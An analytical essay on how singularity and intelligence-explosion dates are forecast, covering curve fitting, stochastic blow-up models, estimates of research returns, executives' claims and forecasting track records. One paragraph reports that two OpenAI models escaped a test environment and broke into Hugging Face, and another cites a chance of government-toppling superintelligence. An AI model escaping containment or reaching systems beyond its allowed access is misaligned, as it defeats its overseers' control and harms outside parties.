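The study also runs its model in separate steps, one milestone at a time. This version has no singularity, for the same reason that Ord's fixed-length rounds had none. It predicts milestones around 2045 and 2065 and continues past the supposed date of infinity.

Modis trusts his list less than many of its users do. One of the timelines he combined came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also suspects that milestones crowd together near the present because people remember recent events better. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. If events seem less important as time passes, a list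 drawn up in any century would show events speeding up towards that century, and a hyperbola fitted to it would always go to infinity soon afterwards.

Modis fitted curves to his list to predict future milestones. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and measured importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. In his exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so the wait between milestones shrinks by the same factor each time and the curve has a blow-up date. This curve predicted new milestones in 2009 and 2015, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

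The predicted infinite change did not happen. Modis wrote in 2012 that he could see no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009, and he took this as evidence for the S-curve. But a neural network won a major image-recognition contest, also in 2012, and many people would now put the rise of such networks on the list, so the result of the test depends on who draws up the list and when.

His broader objection is that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. An exponential that matches the start of the curve is only 15% above it when the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it. If data still look exponential, we can therefore conclude only that any ceiling is at least about seven times the present level.

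Modis goes further and concludes from oil, computer chips and population that the ceiling is at most about 14 times the level at which growth begins to have a serious effect on society. Three examples are too few to support a general rule. S-curves also have a problem similar to the one with t*, because early data barely constrain the ceiling. Modis's S-curve for population in the twentieth century is already flattening, but the one he fits to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He gives that ceiling a margin of error of up to 75%.

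### Five measures of AI

Cam Pedersen applied curve-fitting to AI itself in February 2026, half as a joke, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. The essay uses five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems without anyone having planned them
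- the share of code written by AI

Pedersen first looked for a single date that suited all five. The program tried every date within a chosen range and kept the one with the smallest total error. It always returned the last date in the range, because a hyperbola with a distant blow-up is almost a straight line. Over five years of data, its slope rises by 11% if the blow-up is 100 years away and by only 1% if it is 1,000 years away. When the data have no real upward curve, each later date fits a little better, so the search returns the end of its range, whether that is 2100 or 2500.

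Pedersen therefore checked each measure separately to see whether its fit peaked at a date inside the range. Only the papers about emergent behaviour had such a peak, on a Tuesday in 2034. Leaving out the papers moved the date back to the edge of the range, while leaving out any other measure made no difference. After a reader found mistakes in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and ran the program again, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

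Pedersen says the date measures "human attention, not machine capability". The essay also concludes that the machines are improving at a constant rate, which doesn't follow. Pedersen plotted text per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Exam scores can't rise above 100%, so they could never curve towards infinity, however capable the models became. The measure of AI-written code had only two data points, and a hyperbola can pass through two points whatever date is chosen for the singularity.

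Even the number of papers may not be growing hyperbolically. Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, and an exponential also curves upward. A hyperbola of the kind Pedersen used, with the same slope and curvature at the middle of the record as an exponential growing by 25% a year, goes to infinity about nine years later. METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons, but Pedersen did not fit one to the papers, so the Tuesday in 2034 could come from ordinary exponential growth.

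## How uncertain the date remains when the growth law is known

Curves fitted to history give different dates partly because nobody knows which growth law the history followed. If a forecaster knew the law, its exponent and today's pace, a smooth growth equation would give an exact blow-up date. But improvements in AI arrive one at a time, and nobody knows how long the next one will take. Li and colleagues model improvements as randomly timed, so the blow-up date t* becomes a range of dates with different probabilities. They give the spread in months, but stress that the figures illustrate a model and are not forecasts.

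### The starting values

The numbers come from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, wrote it with 20 others, including senior scientists from OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper uses the research model described earlier, in which λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39.

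Chan and colleagues start with a doubling of AI software quality that takes 4.5 months. With ε = 0.39, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. They stop there, but adding all the remaining doublings brings the total to 19.0 months.

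Li and colleagues' smooth equation blows up sooner, at 16.65 months, because they interpret the 4.5 months differently. They set the initial growth rate so that A would double in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. But the rate starts rising at once, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. Two reasonable meanings of "doubling time" therefore give dates more than two months apart, even without randomness.

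Month zero in these calculations is the moment when AI takes over all of AI research, which has not happened. GovAI's summary of the working paper reports that in August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. To turn "16.65 months" into a calendar date, a forecaster would also need to know when full automation will begin.

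### A spread of dates

In the random model, the wait for the next improvement is like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. The average wait is known, but the chance that the improvement arrives tomorrow stays the same however long people have already waited. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor and shortens the average wait for the next one.

Suppose each improvement doubles A. The average waits are then 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6 and so on, the same series as before, and they add up to 19.0 months. Actual waits vary widely. The first improvement has a 20% chance of arriving within a month and a 5% chance of taking more than 13.5 months. As a result, the blow-up has a 5% chance of coming before month 9.7 and a 5% chance of coming after month 31.9.

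The spread depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Mean blow-up date (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | about 1 in 9 trillion |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Doubling A takes about 70 improvements of 1% each, so short and long waits largely cancel out and the date stays close to that of the smooth equation. When each improvement doubles A, the waits average out much less. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance in the date because it is the longest on average, so a slow first improvement is enough to make the explosion late. Larger steps also make the average date later, because research doesn't speed up until a step is complete.

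Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to reality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an improvement does not correspond directly to anything in the data, and the difficulty of counting OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts shows how hard it would be to measure. Real improvements also vary in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given mean date and starting pace, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size, so variation in size can only widen the spread of possible dates.

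The narrow range in the first row also depends on the waits being independent of one another. The model leaves out shared setbacks, such as a chip shortage or a wrong turn by the whole field, which would slow many improvements at once. The delays would then not cancel out.

Randomness affects when the singularity occurs but not whether it does. The model is certain to blow up if ε is positive and never does if ε is zero or negative, whatever the size of the improvements.

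### Why getting closer doesn't help much

In Li and colleagues' model, the forecast becomes more accurate as the singularity approaches, just as a weather forecast for tomorrow is better than one for next week. The error shrinks when measured in months, but not as a proportion of the time left.

After the first doubling-sized improvement, everything that follows looks exactly like the original process with a faster clock. Every later wait is, on average, 76% as long as the corresponding wait at the start. The whole spread therefore shrinks by the same factor:

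| Improvements so far | Mean time left (months) | 5–95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 7.4–24.3 |
| 9 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 |

The range narrows from 22 months to less than two, so the date can be predicted much more precisely. But in every row the upper end is 3.3 times the lower end. Relative to the time remaining, an observer with a few weeks left is as uncertain as the observer at the start.

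An observer who already knows the growth law learns nothing from waiting without seeing an improvement, because the waits are memoryless. If a month passes without an improvement, the mean time left is still 19.0 months, so the expected date is a month later. The expected date moves gradually later between improvements and jumps earlier when one arrives. A forecaster who kept revising the date this way might look incompetent, but would be making the best possible use of the information.

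Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their worked case, the doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so even starting at month zero is too late to meet the 95% target, and the safeguard has a 14% chance of missing the deadline. Such a plan should depend on the current doubling time instead of a date chosen in advance.

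The result assumes that the forecaster knows ε and the size of the improvements. Not knowing them adds an uncertainty larger than the one that remains when they are known, but it may shrink because the forecaster can learn about them as the process goes on.

### When ε might be barely above zero

A small exponent means a long wait, as it did for the population curves. At the growth rate of the worked case, the wait is 16.65 months for an ε of 0.39, about 14 years for 0.039, and about 139 years for 0.0039.

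Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of the ratio λ/β with a 90% range from 0.727 to 2.094. If β is 1.01, the corresponding range for ε is about −0.28 to 1.10, which includes zero. To see how this uncertainty affects the date, Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the range for λ/β and applied the smooth law. They found a 74% chance that ε is positive. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. (The median is close to Chan and colleagues' seventeen months by coincidence.) Under these assumptions, there is about a 63% chance of blow-up within five years of full automation, an 11% chance of blow-up later than that, and a 26% chance that it never happens.

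These figures are useful, but the average wait is infinite, even among the cases where a blow-up is certain to happen.

Suppose every value of ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Values between 0.1 and 1 have 90% of the probability and give waits of 6.5 to 65 months, which contribute about 15 months to the average. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 have only 9% of the probability, but their waits are ten times as long, so they contribute another 15 months. Each smaller tenfold range of ε also adds about 15 months, so the average wait is infinite even though every individual wait is finite. The same happens with any probability distribution that gives reasonable weight to values of ε just above zero.

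The median wait is still under a year and a half, even though the average is infinite. The average is therefore a useless summary here, and a forecaster should give a median and a range instead. The average is infinite only because of possible waits of centuries and millennia, and no law of AI research could be expected to hold for that long.

Uncertainty about the growth law contributes far more to the chance of a long wait than the random timing of improvements. If the exponent ε is known to be 0.39 and improvements arrive at random, each one a doubling, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. Uncertainty about the exponent raises it to 15%.

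### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues set up a test of whether an observer could at least recognise an explosion once it was under way, and they made the test as easy for the observer as they could. The observer sees every improvement and knows that the average wait between improvements either stays the same for ever or falls by a known proportion each time. After a number of improvements fixed beforehand, the observer must decide which is true, and the chance of error must be no more than 5% in either case.

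| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Mean time of decision (months) | Mean time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 |

If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine of them to decide. By then progress is eleven times as fast as at the start, and probably between 0.85 and 2.8 months remain. If each improvement is tenfold, about eight days remain when the observer can decide. If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can decide at about 6.6 months, with most of the time still to come.

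Smaller improvements let the observer decide sooner because a single wait between improvements is weak evidence. Even under steady growth, when the average wait is 4.5 months, about one in ten lasts half a month or less. But the gap between the two possibilities widens with each improvement, so later waits provide more evidence, and the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement is an eighth of the size, the observer needs about four times as many. Eight times as many arrive in the same period, so the observer can decide in about half the time.

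Real observers would do worse on the same record. They don't know the starting pace, and Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that for this reason alone they would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If observers don't know how much each improvement speeds up research, and the effect could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough. The 5% false-alarm rate also applies only if the test is used once, so someone who repeated it after every improvement would have a higher chance of raising a false alarm.

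A successful test would not prove that a blow-up was coming either, since growth at a rate proportional to A log A also accelerates but has no blow-up date. The test can only distinguish between the two laws the observer started with.

Johansen and Sornette thought they saw oscillations in the population record that sped up towards a singularity. Li and colleagues found that equal-sized improvements do produce such oscillations in the average rate at which the improvements arrive before the blow-up. If each improvement doubles the speed of research, the oscillations change that rate by only about three parts in a thousand trillion. The change reaches 11% only when each improvement makes research ten times as fast. An observer would also have to know the blow-up date already to line up the oscillations.

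A real observer, however, can look at more than the arrival times of improvements. Chan and colleagues' first recommendation to governments is to get better information from inside the leading AI companies. GovAI's summary lists what the companies should report, including how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their research spending. Observers could use such figures to examine the feedback directly instead of inferring it from the arrival times.

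### What the estimates of ε rest on

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of AI research, so estimates of λ/β come from the history of human research. Suppose the number of researchers doubled five times over some long period, while the efficiency of AI software doubled seven times. In the research model, 7/5, or 1.4, is then an estimate of λ/β.

A ratio above 1 means that λ is greater than β, so ε is positive. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of efficiency would then lead to more than one further doubling.

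Eth and Davidson made this kind of comparison between the pace of software progress and the growth in the number of human researchers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill were more cautious in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They reviewed estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In all three areas, a ratio above 1 had much of the probability, but the estimates were so uncertain that a ratio below 1 was also plausible.

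Ho and Whitfill also thought the data were poor. Researchers who measure effort by counting published papers miss ideas that come from another area of AI, or that a company takes from universities. If those contributions grew faster than the counted ones, total effort rose more than the data show and the true ratio is lower. They concluded that experiments designed to measure the returns directly would help more than further analysis of the same history.

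Chan and colleagues also rely on historical data from three areas of AI research. According to Dong Jing's Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), the central estimates they cite for the ratio range from about 1.2 to 1.9. With β at 1.01, ε is between 0.2 and 0.9. At the starting pace of the worked case, the smooth law blows up after 32 months if ε is 0.2 and after 7 months if it is 0.9. The choice of central estimate therefore moves the date far more than randomness does when improvements are small.

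A newer paper, GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Karthik Tadepalli, leaves open even whether progress would keep accelerating. It distinguishes capability, which lets AIs take over more research tasks, from efficiency, which lets them do more work with the same chips on tasks they already perform. Tadepalli finds that, with computing power and human labour fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough, since neither can make up for a lack of the other. Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is on "the knife-edge" between fast enough and too slow. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the paper's simulations.

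The most direct recent evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

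To calculate ε, someone would have to know how much faster research became because of AI alone, but a measured speed-up also reflects other inputs that were growing at the time. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. By mid-August its AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but Li and colleagues point out that this measures activity, and that OpenAI itself acknowledged the effect of extra computing power.

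### Compute and other bottlenecks

The main objection to a positive ε is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it can copy the researchers. Dong lists this among four obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss. The other three are a possible shortage of good training data after 2028, the minimum time that some work takes (training a leading model can take three months or more), and the possibility that the easiest discoveries will run out.

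How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other without limit, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power matters a great deal when the number of researchers grows a millionfold. Suppose computing power is fixed, and a simple standard formula gives the two equal weight at first. If the elasticity is 2, a million times as many researchers make research about 250,000 times as fast. If it is 0.5, research stays just under twice as fast, however many more researchers are added. With an elasticity of 0.5, there is therefore no blow-up without more chips, because extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing.

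*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity with two models. The estimate was above 1 in the baseline model but below 1 in a model of frontier experiments. Whether t* exists depends on which side of 1 the elasticity lies, so this evidence can't settle the question.

In the Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson responded to the objection about experiments and training time by arguing that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so companies might keep shortening them as progress speeds up. This is a good answer to the claim that progress can't accelerate at all. It is a much weaker defence of a literal blow-up, because even a very short fixed delay in the feedback rules one out, so the delay would have to keep shrinking towards zero.

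The objection also bears on METR's finding that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. In one formula used in the argument, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both inputs doubles its speed. If Tadepalli is right, part of the feedback depends on chips and money and would weaken if either ran short.

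Better hardware could work in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues think that AI-driven hardware improvements would make an explosion more likely, and Davidson and colleagues (2026) analysed feedback loops in which several technologies help one another. Li and colleagues model only software, and they list a random version with both software and hardware as an open problem.

The date also depends on how companies use their AI researchers. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting a constant share of them to other work, such as safety, only delays the blow-up. Diverting half would move it from 16.65 months to about 44. Diverting a growing share can prevent it altogether. With Chan and colleagues' central values, growth becomes exponential if companies divert 47% of the AI workforce once AI is ten times as capable as at the start, 85% once it is a thousand times as capable, and a share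 that keeps rising along the same curve after that. The growth law therefore depends partly on companies' future choices, which no measurement made today can reveal.

### How the authors read the infinity

Chan and colleagues treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction, and note that physical limits must eventually bring λ/β below 1. GovAI's summary calls the evidence for a radical acceleration "preliminary." *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which builds on Eth and Davidson's work, describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose authors "don't put much faith in the specific numbers."

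Chan and colleagues' main result concerns a finite speed-up. In their model, AI companies reach ten times today's speed after about seventeen months of full automation, at which point they would make a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. This milestone is more believable than an infinity, but its date is hardly more certain. In the random model with doubling-sized improvements, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first few waits, so the standard deviation, a measure of how far the date typically falls from its mean, is about seven months both for the nine doublings that lead to the tenfold speed-up and for the blow-up itself.

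## What forecasters put a date on instead

Chan and colleagues date a tenfold speed-up, which is a finite event, and most published singularity dates are also for finite events. Except for the researchers who fit hyperbolas to historical data, nearly everyone who names a year is predicting when a machine will be able to do a particular thing.

### The events behind the famous dates

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, according to the blog post *How's that Singularity coming along?*, and expected the event within thirty years. But he knew that the writer Charles Platt had complained of AI enthusiasts making such claims for the past thirty years. Anyone can keep saying "within thirty years" without ever being wrong, so Vinge also named calendar years. His forecast dates only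 the crossing of a threshold, although AI in his stories usually becomes godlike almost at once afterward, as the blogger Noah Smith recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Kurzweil gave two dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". To pass, a computer must convince human judges, in a typed conversation, that it is a person. The second date is 2045, which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as the time when humans and computers essentially merge. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, so someone who thought a millionfold increase was enough would have named a date ten doublings earlier.

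Quiroz-Gutierrez also writes that Kurzweil's singularity involves an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress, whereas Altman's is gradual. But Kurzweil himself denied that there would be any rupture, so his view is closer to Altman's than this contrast suggests.

### Announcements that it has arrived

In 2026 several people who run AI companies stopped forecasting the singularity and said it had begun. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity", and compared it to an event horizon because there is no way back (LaPresse, 2026). Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that an AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" (The Star, *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, 2026). For Vinge, the singularity was the arrival of such an AI,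 which Musk still placed in the future.

In February, Musk also called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026). By the end of July he was writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity" (*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Axios, 2026).

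In June 2025, Altman wrote that we were already past the event horizon. His best-known statement came in a podcast released on 25 July 2026: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the word as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. On another podcast, released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Although AI progressed very fast over those eighteen months, Altman described the singularity first as past, then as present, and then as still to come.

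He probably meant different things. In December he described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, as a button that people have not yet pushed. He was not confident that pushing it would go well. He wanted governments to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, declared that "the singularity is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, which he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI's results in mathematics, drug candidates that researchers had found with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. This evidence shows that AI can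 do some science, but not that it has caused the speed-up his definition requires. Clark himself expected science as a whole to speed up in the next few years.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Musk and Altman soon after the July podcast in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and tried several definitions himself.

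One was technological growth beyond human control. Days before Altman's podcast, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marcus replied that someone at OpenAI had started the test, that the usual safeguards were off, and that people can still switch AI off. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, added that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and had set no goals of their own. These are good reasons to think AI was not out of control in July, but they don't show that the next escape will be as easy to stop.

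Marcus also considered Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He had earlier made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do at most two. He counted before the autumn's results in mathematics, but even an AI that could do many more of the ten would fall short of Good's definition.

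| If "singularity" means that … | Had it happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Yes, at the leading companies |
| AI makes science too fast for people to follow | Clark thinks it has begun |
| AI improves itself with little human guidance | No. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals and checked the results, and Altman still put it in the future in December |
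| people can no longer control the technology | No, according to Marcus |
| people can no longer see ahead | No, according to Marcus |
| people merge with AI through brain implants | No |
| a machine far surpasses everyone at everything | No |
| intelligence becomes infinite | No, and known physics rules it out |

Marcus is right about the definitions he tried, but he left out the mildest one, in the first row, which is the easiest to defend. He and the executives disagree partly about what AI can do and partly about which row's definition to use. More evidence can settle only their disagreement about what AI can do.

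### How well people have dated milestones

Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put the event 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular theory is that people expect AI to arrive at about the end of their own lives, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test this gave a date within five years of that point.

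The study found no sign that expertise helped. However, Armstrong had to reduce each prediction to a single date for human-level AI. When someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and when someone predicted only a superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged. Some of the predictions that are fifty years apart may therefore be about different events. His rule also reduces Vinge's window to 2017, which has passed, although the window runs until the end of 2030.

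A prediction isn't wrong just because it resembles past failures. People who said in 1970 that AI was 20 years away were mistaken, but those who said the same in 2012 were predicting 2032, which is well within the range that forecasters give now.

Research on expertise had also led Armstrong and Sotala to predict the poor results. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right. The arrival of the first human-level AI is a one-time event, and most people who forecast it decades ahead never learn whether they were right.

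Forecasters get feedback when they predict smaller milestones a year or two ahead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
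| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
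| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. The largest miss, in the last row of the table, was off by 28 years. It comes from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

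Todd blames his errors on two things. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores by expecting them to keep rising by the same number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% may be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. From 4%, four more gains of two points lead to 12%, while four doublings lead to 64%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved, as research on feedback would suggest.

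Todd's scoring makes the forecasts look slightly more pessimistic than they were, because he did it in October and many of them ran to the end of December. Scoring early can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue will prove too high. The early scoring doesn't explain the results in mathematics, or those for forecasts that had already reached their deadline in 2025.

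Musk, by contrast, predicted a broader milestone too early. According to Electrek (2026), he said in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, and when it didn't, he moved the date to 2026. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's study were also too early. Forecasters therefore can't correct today's dates simply by making them all earlier. Most of the forecasters Todd scored were also right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now, so they predicted its abilities less accurately than its economic effects.

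The miss in mathematics fits Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from plenty of work and money, like steady improvements in computer chips, and people predict it fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. AI solved one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. An event that depends on insight can evidently come much sooner than people expect, as well as much later.

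### The range of dates at the end of 2026

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November (Patel, 2026), he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

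Patel's main argument is that AI can now do by persistent effort much of what used to take insight. It solves well-defined mathematical problems by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask deep new questions or found new branches of mathematics. But he thinks AI research hardly needs this, because the companies care whether a method works, not why. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which came out in 2017. Its main ingredient was already known, and a researcher friend of his argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

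This is a good reason to expect AI research to speed up, but the comparison is limited because a computer can check a finished proof without training anything, while testing a new idea about training may need a long run on scarce chips. Patel answered readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He kept his forecast of 2030 but agreed that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive.

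Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is a conversation from 27 November between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research, a different milestone, will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion within about three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought these probabilities similar enough to call for much the same preparation. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could keep accelerating progress for long.

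The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His forecast assumes that nobody slows the research down.

At the other end, Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade. In the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", which is also a joke about predicted dates that never get closer. Most of the article is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he argued that computing had raced ahead while transport and much else had barely changed. For example, his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken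 by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

That argument concerns how far progress in one field spreads to others, so it can't be used to predict when AI will surpass people. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (29 November 2026), a newer and more cautious statement by Quiggin, describes two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents make AI grow until it takes over the economy. In the other, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but changes most others little. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" at present, but says that no one can tell for sure.

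### What makes a milestone datable

A forecaster can date an event properly only if people can later agree on whether it happened. This takes a finite threshold, a test for crossing it, and someone to judge the result. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has the first two, but people can still dispute how long the conversation should last and who should judge it. Armstrong and Sotala contrast this forecast with a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader must first work out what would count as one. Some milestones need hardly any judging. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and anyone with a computer could check that.

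Clear questions have become more valuable because AI can now help to answer them. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on less usual questions, including conditional ones. When superhuman AI will arrive is an unusual question, and the answer depends partly on what governments do.

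Making a prediction testable usually makes it weaker. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of a mathematical result that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A machine could still outperform every person in every situation that people will ever meet, so the testable version excludes almost nothing, even though the result seems to rule out superhuman AI. Similarly, a forecaster who replaces "intelligence becomes infinite" with "AI matches the best researchers" makes a claim that can come true, but no longer predicts that progress will then accelerate uncontrollably.

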